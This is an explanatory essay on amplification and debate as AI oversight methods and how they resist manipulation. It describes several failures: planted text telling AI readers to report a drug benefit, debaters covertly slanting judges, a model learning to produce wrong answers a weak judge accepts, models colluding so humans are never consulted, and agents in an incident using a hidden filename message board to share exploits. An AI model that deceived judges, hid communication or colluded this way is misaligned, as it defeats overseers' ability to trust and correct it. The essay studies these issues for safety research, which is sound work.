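# Debate and amplification: how two methods of overseeing AI resist manipulation

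## What are amplification and debate, and how could part of such a system steer its answer?

Amplification and debate are two proposed methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge well unaided. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a person or a weaker model, who picks the winner. Researchers class both as scalable oversight, the general term for methods of supervising AI systems on such tasks. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

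Both methods give part of the work to AI systems that nobody can fully trust. Each part, such as a copy of the model answering a subquestion or a debater arguing a point, is a subprocess. A subprocess could change the final answer to one that an honest run of the procedure would not have produced, which is called steering, or manipulation. An outsider can also steer the answer, for instance by planting text in a document that the system will read.

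### Questions that nobody can check directly

To train a model, people need some way to tell good output from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Irving and colleagues add the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person can recognise even if they can't demonstrate one.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale" and gives the design of a public transit system as an example. No single person can make sense of all the relevant data, and the long-term results of a design take ten years to appear. Trainers can use a substitute measure such as user ratings, but a model strongly optimized for high ratings may get them by manipulating the users.

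The difficulty has grown as models take on whole projects. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science study. The agent makes many small choices, and it could run hundreds of comparisons between subgroups and report only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find that hard to spot from the finished paper.

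Or suppose a person asks an AI system whether the published evidence shows that a drug works, and 99 studies are relevant. The person could check any one of them in an afternoon or two, but checking all 99 would take months. The bare answer "yes, it works" doesn't show whether the system checked the studies or guessed.

Both methods rely on decomposition, or breaking a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it. Here, the subquestion for each of the 99 studies is whether it is sound and finds a benefit. Suppose the drug counts as working if a majority of the studies, at least 50, pass. A rule like this, which turns the answers to subquestions into an answer to the original question, is called an aggregator. No serious medical reviewer would count studies this way, since a trial with 20 patients would weigh as much as one with 20,000, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Li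 and colleagues use the same numbers for their social science example.

### One cycle of amplification

The overseer is the person who splits the questions and combines the answers. For the drug question, the overseer gives each of the 99 subquestions to a separate copy of the model, counts 61 answers in favour and answers that the drug works. The copies can judge a whole study only because they learned to in earlier cycles, when the overseer split the assessment of a single study into smaller questions, such as whether the researchers assigned patients at random and how many patients dropped out. In each cycle, the overseer splits a question into subquestions but doesn't split those any further.

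A person with 99 assistants gives better answers than one assistant alone, but slowly. So distillation follows: trainers take the question and the overseer's final answer as a training example, and train the model to produce that answer in one step. Then the cycle starts again with the improved model in the role of assistant. If H stands for the human overseer and Xₜ for the model after t cycles, the whole procedure is

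Xₜ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₜ)).

Christiano and colleagues explain that the procedure can start with an untrained model. At first the model answers at random and can't help the overseer, so it learns only the simple answers that the overseer can give alone. Once it has learned those, the overseer can use its help to answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and the model then learns those answers too. Because human time is scarce, their design trains another model to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and this imitation generates the examples from which the main model learns. The tree of subquestions is used only in training. The finished model answers directly, and its reasoning need not follow the tree.

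*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search uses a neural network's first guesses to find better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no outside score, and the only standard for a good answer is how the overseer puts the pieces together. The post therefore lists conditions that nobody has shown to hold in general. Distillation must not introduce aims that the overseer lacks, and a group of well-behaved copies must also behave well as a whole.

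The ideal behind the loop is a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that same person would if they, too, had the machine. The person can then consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Training only approximates this. If each overseer consults two copies of the model, and the model starts out useless, then after one cycle the model imitates one person working alone, after two cycles a team of three, and after ten cycles a team of 1,023. These figures rest on the strong assumption that distillation loses nothing.

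### One debate

Irving and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob. Both see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Training pushes each debater to win as often as possible.

On the drug question, Alice answers that it works and Bob that it does not. Alice states that 66 of the 99 studies are sound and find a benefit. Bob replies that study 41 does not belong on that list, because its researchers counted patients who left the trial as recovered. Alice answers that they did so only in a side analysis, and quotes the main result. The judge now has one passage in one study to check. If Bob turns out to be right about it, Bob wins, even with 65 other studies still standing, because under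 the rules that Irving and colleagues propose one exposed flaw is enough. (A debater with a lot of weak evidence can state a level of confidence for each piece, and the opponent can then attack only the overconfident ones.)

Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The debate is needed only in training, after which the system can answer without an opponent or a judge.

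Recent versions are often simpler. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind had one Gemini model play both parts on mathematics problems, writing a solution as Alice and a critique of it as Bob. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgement supplies the reward.) A smaller Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

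All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat the claim as an empirical question to test separately in each setting.

### Where steering can enter

Irving and colleagues divide an amplified system into a Questioner that produces subquestions, an Answerer that answers them and a Checker that combines the answers. The system's final answer can be steered through any of these parts, through the original input, or through the overseer or judge who reads the results.

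The input can steer the answer. Some of the 99 studies may be fraudulent, and one might contain a sentence telling AI readers to report a benefit. The wording of the question can also affect the result, since "does the evidence show that the drug works?" and "is there evidence that the drug works?" may get different answers. Neither procedure requires anyone to see the whole input. In amplification, the overseer looks up small parts when necessary, and in debate, the debaters reveal selected passages to the judge. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the revealed passages are genuine.

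Whoever chooses the subquestions can strongly influence the answer. Someone who asks whether patients improved in each study, but not whether they improved more than patients on a placebo, can get 99 honest answers that lead to a false conclusion. A person chooses the subquestions at first, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a very capable model might take over this job too.

A debater usually has many true statements it could win with, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that it can select, frame and order them to serve another aim. In their mathematical model, a debater makes small adjustments in every round, too small to change the verdict, and the information these carry about an unrelated matter adds up over the rounds. On the drug question, a debater might win with a correct answer and also leave the judge with a slanted picture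 of the manufacturer. This example is an extrapolation, because the model measures how much information reaches the judge, not how far it misleads the judge.

The most obvious way to steer the answer is to answer a subquestion falsely. For example, one copy of the model could report that study 41 finds a benefit when it does not. The effect depends on how close the count is. If 49 studies really support the drug, one false yes changes the final answer from no to yes, but if only 33 do, it takes 17. In a debate, an opponent can also challenge a false statement, but the opponent may be able to tell that an argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

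The aggregator can distort the result even if every subquestion is answered correctly. For example, if each published study gets one vote, a manufacturer that publishes the same trial as six papers gets six votes. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that all parties accept before the debate begins. This prevents anyone from changing the rule partway through, but doesn't ensure that the rule is good. In amplification, aggregation is less strictly defined, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to involve value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. If a model learns to make those judgements on the overseer's behalf, it can tilt the answer without misreporting any study.

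The remaining part of the system is the overseer or judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure does not apply to rhetorical tricks in general. An overseer in amplification also reads text that a model wrote and might be open to the same tricks, but the study did not test that.

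### Errors, attacks and learned deception

A wrong answer about study 41 can have very different causes. One is random error, where the copy misread a table but would probably read it correctly on another run. If each copy gets one study in a hundred wrong, 99 subquestions produce about one mistake on average. When mistakes are equally likely in either direction, they rarely change the majority unless the count was already very close.

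An attack is an input that makes a model or a person fail reliably. Suppose a certain phrase in an abstract makes the model report a benefit regardless of the data. Every copy of the model shares this weakness, so asking again gives the same wrong answer. The phrase might never appear in ordinary papers, but an attacker will look for it. People have similar weaknesses, and may give in to a threat or accept an argument that should not convince them.

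A model can learn to mislead its judge without any attacker being involved. Kenton and colleagues also trained their Gemini model without an opponent, rewarding whatever solutions the weaker judge accepted. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Nobody had told it to deceive, and the result does not depend on whether it had anything like an intention to.

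For now, the evidence that training on human approval does the same to human judges is weaker than the evidence from AI judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24.1% on a reading comprehension test and by 18.3% on programming problems. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim.

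Learned deception and attacks can overlap. A debater in training tries many phrasings, and if one reliably persuades the judge, the reward reinforces it, so the model has found an attack by trial and error. Both also differ from random error in how their failures cluster. Seventeen false answers in the drug's favour would be very unlikely if the 99 copies made independent mistakes, but unsurprising if the copies shared a flaw that most of the studies triggered.

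## How are amplification and debate related?

Irving and colleagues call amplification and debate approximately equivalent because in theory they can solve the same class of problems. The main difference is who chooses which parts of a question to examine. In amplification, a person or a model trained to imitate one chooses them, whereas in debate an opponent looking for a mistake does.

### Two descriptions of PSPACE

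The comparison comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input, n. Theorists treat polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as manageable, but exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes unmanageable. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the prime numbers with up to n binary digits. A computer can test the numbers one by one while storing only the current number and the running total, but it has to test about 2ⁿ numbers.

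PSPACE can also be described in two other ways. It is the class of problems that amount to asking who wins a two-player game under perfect play, provided that the game has a polynomial number of moves and the result is easy to check, which fits debate. Amplification fits the other description, in which PSPACE is the class of problems that a procedure can solve by recursion, splitting a question into smaller questions and splitting those in turn, through a polynomial number of levels. The resulting tree of questions can have exponentially many branches even though it has few levels.

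Irving and colleagues build up the game version one turn at a time. They replace the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H alone can settle only questions that are easy to answer. If Alice may first supply some evidence x, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice can win exactly when

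∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that for the question q there is some x that convinces H whatever y Bob chooses. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and a polynomial number of turns gives PSPACE.

This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power too strong, and Irving and colleagues present the whole comparison as an analogy. Theorists still use the same framework. Li and colleagues, for example, model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question yes or no, and look for debates that consult it as rarely as possible.

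### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a debate can settle a very large question, and a small version of their example can illustrate both methods. There are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 of them are no larger than 50. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and she says 15 and 11. The judge can see that these add up to 26. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

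| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Part that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 88–100 |
| 88–100 | 3 | 2 | 88–94 |
| 88–94 | 2 | 1 | 88–91 |
| 88–91 | 2 | 1 | 90–91 |
| 90–91 | 1 | 0 | 91 |

After seven halvings, the dispute is about whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91, so Bob wins. The judge has checked seven small sums and tested one number. If Alice had answered 25 and counted honestly from there, Bob could not have pointed to a half with a false count.

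Amplification answers every branch of this tree and adds up the results. The overseer asks one copy of the model for the number of primes up to 50 and another for the number from 51 to 100, then adds the two. The copies learned to count these shorter ranges in earlier cycles. Written out in full, the tree has 100 tests of single numbers and 99 sums. If the model mistakes 91 for a prime, the count for 90–91 is 1 instead of 0, and the extra prime passes up through seven correct sums to give a total of 26 instead of 25. The ordinary procedure does not draw attention to that branch.

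The whole tree grows much faster than the single path a debate follows. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, a debate needs 100 halvings, while the full tree ends in about 10³⁰ single numbers. But Bob can only choose the correct half if he knows the true count for it, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. In debate, the debaters do this work instead of the judge.

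The judge therefore learns about the whole tree from a single path only if Bob chose it well. If Bob had challenged the range from 1 to 50, where Alice's count of 15 is correct, she would have defended it successfully and the judge would have accepted 26. Beth Barnes, who had studied debate at OpenAI, likewise said in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing debater raised the relevant criticisms. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but the result is some evidence of who is stronger, as long as both were trying to win.

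*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little the judge has to read. The computation is laid out as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose value he says is wrong, and the judge reads its location, its value and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper also proves that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In this protocol Alice fills in the entire tree, much as amplification does, and Bob says where to look. The proof again relies on all-powerful debaters.

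### How close the match is

Amplification needs a separate proof, which Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). In his proof, the overseer receives a snapshot of a computer's memory, carries out one step of the computation, and passes the new snapshot to a copy of the model. Each copy does the same until the computation stops, and the copies then pass the answer back up the chain. Because a PSPACE problem needs only polynomial memory, every snapshot is small enough for the idealised human to handle. The proof assumes that the model has learned to imitate this process perfectly.

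In a follow-up, *weak hch accesses exp*, Hubinger showed that the same kind of amplification can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains all of PSPACE and probably more. The overseer asks small questions, such as which symbol was at position j after i steps, so nobody has to handle a whole snapshot, and even an enormous i takes little space to write down. But the answer for step i depends on answers for step i − 1, so the tree can become exponentially deep. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification of polynomial depth, which lacks this extra power.

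Changing the rules can make debate more powerful too. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their 2019 research at OpenAI, describes a version in which a debater can question copies of the opponent that cannot see each other's answers. In theory, this cross-examination lets debate solve problems in NEXP, a class that contains EXP. So only some versions of the two methods are equivalent.

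People also disagree about how well such proofs apply to systems that can actually be built. One commenter on Hubinger's first post argued that real computers probably can't solve problems that need more than polynomial time. If so, nobody can build a model that plays these games perfectly, and safety arguments about perfect play don't carry over to real models. Another replied that the complexity classes were only an analogy for human ability. A person can solve a tiny puzzle of a kind that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is easy in the theorists' sense. The reply seems right about what the classes measure, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's main worry. The proofs show that the judge's limited ability need not be the bottleneck, but they don't show whether training finds anything close to perfect play.

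### Who chooses what to check

The three parts of an amplified system correspond roughly to the three roles in a debate. The Answerer is like Alice, since both give answers and have to stand by them. The Checker, which combines the answers, is like the judge. In the prime example, the Checker and the judge only need to add two numbers at a time and test a single number at the end. The Questioner is like Bob, but this match is the weakest of the three.

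In ordinary amplification, the Questioner asks what a person would ask, whether or not that would expose a mistake. Bob, by contrast, is trained to win, so he learns to choose the challenge that most damages Alice's case. Irving and colleagues describe debate as having two powerful agents that compete to explain things to a judge, and amplification as having one powerful agent and two stand-ins for humans.

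Each method therefore needs its own assumption about people. Debate needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie, while ordinary amplification needs it to be harder than questioning a lie, where a human, or an imitation of one, thinks up the questions. For example, many people test whether a number is prime by trying 2, 3 and 5, none of which divides 91. A Questioner that copied this habit would get three truthful answers and accept the false claim that 91 is prime. In debate, Bob only has to say "7 times 13", and the judge can confirm it in seconds without having thought of trying 7.

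On the earlier drug question, an overseer might always ask whether a study assigned patients at random and how many dropped out. A model could answer both truthfully about a study whose researchers had switched to a more flattering outcome measure after seeing the data. If the overseer never asks about outcome measures, the flaw goes unnoticed in every cycle of training. In a debate, an opponent who had read the study could point it out.

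In a 2018 forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano said the main advantage of debate is that a debater that can plan ahead could steer the discussion towards an error buried deep in an amplification tree. Such an error may never come up in amplification training, which visits only some of the branches. Christiano had used this advantage as his main argument for debates as early as 2015.

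Letting an opponent choose the claim has a drawback, though. Bob gains if the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if the answer is right, so he may choose the claim that is hardest to defend over one that is false. A Questioner that imitates a disinterested person has no such motive. In the same discussion, Christiano described a version of amplification that comes closer to debate. The model gives two answers to a question and is rewarded if the human, helped by subquestions, prefers its answer. Its answer to each subquestion is still tested in the same way as its answer to the main question. In a debate, by contrast, Alice and Bob make every statement to support their side of the original dispute. A copy of the model that reports on study 41 is rewarded for that report, while Alice and Bob each benefit from whatever version of study 41 helps their case.

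In a reply on the forum, Irving agreed that amplification looks less adversarial when the model learns purely by imitation, but wrote that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely very heavily on that feature. The two training signals create different incentives to manipulate people, and a developer can use either or both in amplification.

### Choosing a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate a short debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is not enough to end it, because after Bob's first move the judge might have felt sure Bali was right and forgotten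 about the passport.

Alice and Bob follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. Changing course counts as defeat. If Alice answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she would lose, because Bali had been enough to refute Alaska. Irving later called the example overly simple, and it does leave out a lot of strategy. A perfect player in Alice's position would have named the best destination at the start and not relied on a passport objection with such an obvious reply.

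Amplification splits the same question into smaller ones. Barnes described a person who sends one copy of themselves to look up flight prices, another to compare climates and a third to check travel restrictions, then combines what they report.

A shallow debate can do more than a shallow amplification tree, most clearly when the human can compare any two destinations but can't survey them all. Suppose there are 64 destinations. In a debate, Alice names one and Bob names a rival. If Alice doesn't name the best, Bob can name a better one and win, so under perfect play Alice has to start with the best. The human makes one comparison. An amplification tree built from pairwise comparisons works like a knockout tournament, with 63 comparisons in six rounds. With 1,024 destinations, the tree needs 1,023 comparisons in ten rounds, while the debate still needs one.

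Debate gains this advantage because Bob searches all the destinations himself and shows the judge only the result, so the judge doesn't have to know which rival to ask about. If Bob doesn't know of the best place either, the traveller may end up somewhere mediocre, and the transcript won't show it.

Debate's advantage also depends on the kind of question. Debate suits finding the best of many options, because a debater can refute a bad answer by naming one better option. In a counting question, a debater can't show that a total of 26 is too high by pointing to a single number. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate over even a simple statistic, such as the average of a large data set, has to work down through smaller and smaller subsets. In the prime example, both methods used a tree seven levels deep.

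### Combining the two methods

The simplest hybrid keeps amplification but trains the Questioner as an adversary. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding the Questioner for helping the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. It could then learn to ask whether 7 divides 91, or which destination is better than Alaska, even if no human would have thought to ask. Because people no longer need to come up with good enough questions, debate loses its advantage on shallow trees. But the reward also gives the Questioner an incentive to make correct answers look inconsistent. Developers can also make debate more like amplification by training the debaters partly on statements that people wrote.

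Hubinger worked out another version in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), where IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification. The overseer splits a question in two, and a second model, called the adversary, predicts how well the main model would answer each part. The procedure usually works through the part with the worse predicted answer in detail and accepts the main model's direct answer to the other. The choice is partly random so that the procedure doesn't always follow the same branches. Concentrating on the parts with worse predictions saves human effort and lets a reviewer look first at the branches most likely to contain an error.

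Unlike Bob, this adversary earns reward for accurate predictions, so it gains nothing by persuading a judge that a good answer is bad. But it controls what people see. Hubinger warns that if both models had goals of their own, they might cooperate to make sure that nobody ever consulted the human about a particular question. The safeguard could also fail if one model became much stronger than the other.

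In *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020), Hubinger goes further and has amplified models debate each other. If M is the model, then Amp(M) is a human who can consult M. For each question, Amp(M) produces an argument that includes an answer. The argument goes into a shared record with a trace of how Amp(M) arrived at it, so the other side can inspect the reasoning as well as the conclusion. If Amp(M) then decides that the argument isn't a sufficient answer, the other side makes the next argument. At the end, one side wins if the odd-numbered arguments are judged more helpful, and the other if the even-numbered ones are.

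M then learns mainly from a debate reward, which is positive for the winning side and negative for the losing side, and an imitation loss, which measures how far M's own output is from what the human produced with M's help. (Hubinger also adds a penalty for catastrophic behaviour.) If trainers gradually reduce the weight of the debate reward to zero, they end up with pure amplification. If they remove the imitation loss instead, they end up with pure debate. The length of the exchange has a similar effect. If Amp(M) always accepts the first argument, no opponent speaks and only amplification remains, while longer exchanges bring the procedure closer to debate.

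Hubinger presents this as a strength, because the debate runs only when amplification alone isn't giving good enough answers. That depends on Amp(M) detecting inadequate answers. If a flaw in M makes a wrong first argument look sufficient, the exchange ends before an opponent can object, so M's most convincing errors would get the least scrutiny.

A commenter on the post raised a different problem. The theory of debate covers two players who both try to win, but here every argument passes through a human who isn't playing to win. The commenter imagined a model advising a person on rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This person dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock instead a third of the time. A model that wants to win should therefore recommend paper 1/2 of the time, scissors 1/3 and rock 1/6. The person then plays paper 1/2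 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the time and rock 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 of the time, which is the right mix. The model can't satisfy both of its training objectives, because the debate reward favors this skewed advice while the imitation loss favors copying the even mix that the person actually plays.

Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the procedure to end up as amplification, so a change in the debate's equilibrium didn't worry him much. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly identical in most cases, which would remove the conflict. The commenter's example raises a problem for that reply. Suppose the model starts by recommending each move a third of the time and learns only by imitation, while the person's dislike of paper never changes. The person plays paper 2/9 of the time, and the next model recommends it at that rate. Paper's share falls by a third in every cycle and is below 1% after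 ten cycles. M and Amp(M) do become nearly identical, but both almost never choose paper, so an opponent can exploit them by always playing rock.

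## How can one corrupted part affect the rest of an amplified system?

An amplified system calls the same model many times, and each call adds a chance of failure. If each of 1,000 calls fails independently with probability 0.001, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%.

Whether one failure matters depends partly on how the aggregator combines answers. In the drug example, a single false report rarely changes a majority of 99 studies, while in the prime example one mistake changed the total. Christiano worries most about a copy that stops cooperating altogether. He calls an agent corrigible if it answers honestly, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and helps people notice and correct mistakes. He imagines that a copy of himself might, on one day in a million, feel an irresistible urge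 to watch the world burn. That copy would pick whichever answer does the most damage, so the rest of the system may not reduce the effect.

### Voting against random failures

A simple remedy is to make each call three times and take the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with probability p, at least two of the three fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million. Over 1,000 questions, the chance of at least one failed vote falls from 63% to 0.3%, but the system has to make 3,000 calls. Christiano calls it reliability amplification when several agents that usually behave well are combined into a group that does so more often. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, also concludes that reliability has to grow along with capability.

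Repeated training cycles make this problem worse. Suppose an overseer makes ten calls per question, any failed call ruins the answer, and distillation preserves the failure rate. If a model fails once in a million runs, the amplified answers fail about ten times in a million, and the next model learns to imitate those answers. After six cycles, the failure rate is about 63%.

If three independent teams answer each question and vote, a failure rate of p becomes roughly 10p within each team and 3 × (10p)² = 300p² after the vote. This is an improvement only if p is below 1/300. One cycle lowers a model's failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.03%, but raises a rate of 1% to about 2.6%.

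Many questions have no single right answer to vote for, so in Christiano's scheme three agents talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The system picks at random among the most approved. If one agent is malicious and the other two can't tell good proposals from bad, the pick is bad a third of the time. If each agent is malicious with probability p, the chance that one of the three is malicious is about 3p, so the overall failure rate is about p, the same as without a vote. For the vote to lower that rate, the honest agents have to recognise good proposals at a rate better than chance and be about as capable as the malicious one. A much smarter malicious agent could tip the choice between the two honest agents' proposals towards one with a flaw that neither of them can see.

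When steps are tiny and have clear answers, voting can keep errors out of very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that samples answers to each step until one is k votes ahead. If the right answer comes up 90% of the time and competes with only one wrong answer, the wrong one wins with probability 1/(1 + 9ᵏ). At k = 8 that is about one in 43 million, which gives a 98% chance of getting all of a million steps right. The calculation again treats the samples as independent.

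### Errors that the copies share

In practice, language models tend to fail on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, or rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. The random variation between samples was independent, but the models also tended to err in the same direction on each question. As a result, the errors of samples from different models had a correlation of 0.591, and averaging 30 samples was only as effective as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

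A multiple-choice benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), produced a similar result. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

Using models from different developers may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture share more errors, but the Fermi study found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so voting may not work better with better models.

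Even if copies rarely fail together, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below the rate of these shared failures. In the earlier system with 1,000 questions and three copies voting on each, suppose a tenth of all failures come from something in the question that makes every copy fail. A vote then fails about once in 10,000 times instead of 3 times in a million, and the chance of at least one failed vote rises from 0.3% to about 10%.

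If an attacker's argument convinces one copy of Christiano to sabotage the work, it will also convince ten copies, so having them vote won't help. Voting can even make things worse: if an input corrupts each copy independently with probability 0.9, a majority of three fails 97% of the time. Christiano therefore treats resistance to attacks as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification, and he proposes to solve it by restricting what each copy sees.

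### Up and down the tree

A corrupted copy can affect the copy above it through its answer. Suppose study 41 contains a planted passage that persuades the copy reading it to promote the drug. That copy can report a false benefit, which corrupts one vote. It can also add an argument to its report, for instance that the overseer should ignore the 40 smallest studies. If the overseer accepts the argument, it will also ignore 40 uncorrupted reports.

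The overseer can then spread the problem downwards, because every subquestion it writes is an input to another copy. In 2022 David Udell, then a PhD student in philosophy, analysed such inputs as "adversarial questions", which lead a researcher in the tree to change goals and stop answering in good faith. Udell thought a carefully chosen person could resist most ideological arguments, but worried more about credible threats. In one of Udell's examples, a copy runs a powerful theorem prover to check its work, and the program returns a valid proof that someone will simulate many instances of the copy and torture them forever unless it acts in a certain way. Nobody has encountered such a proof, but Udell argued that a system searching a vast number of ideas might.

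Short messages offer some protection, since few people change their values because of a sentence. Udell thought it much harder to make a convincing case for a worldview in a 280-character tweet than in a book, but wasn't confident that such a tweet was impossible. A commenter pointed out that the first message only has to make the overseer curious enough to ask another question, whose answer can continue the argument.

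An outsider could exploit the same route. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described a message that looks innocuous but causes some part of HCH to produce a harmful question while processing it. On the drug question, a manufacturer might publish several harmless-looking appendices, knowing that a careful overseer will ask a copy to combine them. The system would then assemble the attack itself, and a filter that checks each incoming document would miss it.

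Something like this spread has already happened among deployed agents, though not in an amplification tree. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents used filenames in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board, where they shared exploits. In some cases they reasoned that they should carry on because of "peers doing it". It is unclear how much the messages changed them, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

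Anderson distinguishes this spread between agents from cases where many agents encounter the same harmful feature in a shared environment, such as a website or code repository, without any agent having to persuade another. Anderson cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found spread between agents easy to mitigate at present, but notes that researchers may have trouble simulating the kinds of ideas that would catch on.

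### Attractors

Corruption can also arise without an attacker. In a deep tree, messages pass between copies of the same person many times, and some messages form an attractor, a set in which a person who reads one message tends to write another from the same set. One critic of HCH gives the example of very sad text, which might put its reader in a mood to write more of it.

When a message drifts slightly from an attractor's pattern, ordinary human reactions pull the next one back toward it. A finely tuned display of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would make a poor attractor, because a slightly imperfect copy would stop working. The critic's better candidates include a particular way of framing the problem, a joke people can't resist sharing, a seductive conspiracy theory and an argument that everyone should be working on something else. On the drug question, for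 example, an overseer who starts by asking about bias will get reports full of possible bias, which prompt more questions about bias.

A pattern travels further when it is more likely to survive each message. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has a 35% chance of passing intact through ten levels, and at 99% per message that chance rises to 90%. These numbers are illustrative. The critic also called the guesses about human attractors speculation.

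Some attractors only waste time. A copy asked about malaria vaccines might ask about malaria drugs, and the copy that receives this question might ask about vaccines again. Ought proposes giving each branch a budget of calls, which cuts off such a loop. The budget doesn't help when the tree finishes normally with a distorted answer.

Another researcher replied that ordinary human research has attractors too, and that if an accurate imitation of human researchers is bound to get stuck, then so are the researchers. The critic partly agreed but pointed to differences. Every copy in HCH has the same psychology, the messages between copies carry much less than a person remembers overnight, and each copy is expected to return an answer. Imitating a whole community instead of one person could reduce the sameness, but the more people and sources the community includes, the more likely it is that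 text from a hostile AI gets in.

### Subagents that persist

In the version described so far, which researchers call weak HCH, each copy answers one question and then disappears. In strong HCH, a subagent persists, so the copy that consulted it can send follow-up messages. Messages can also contain pointers to subagents, so that other copies can consult those subagents.

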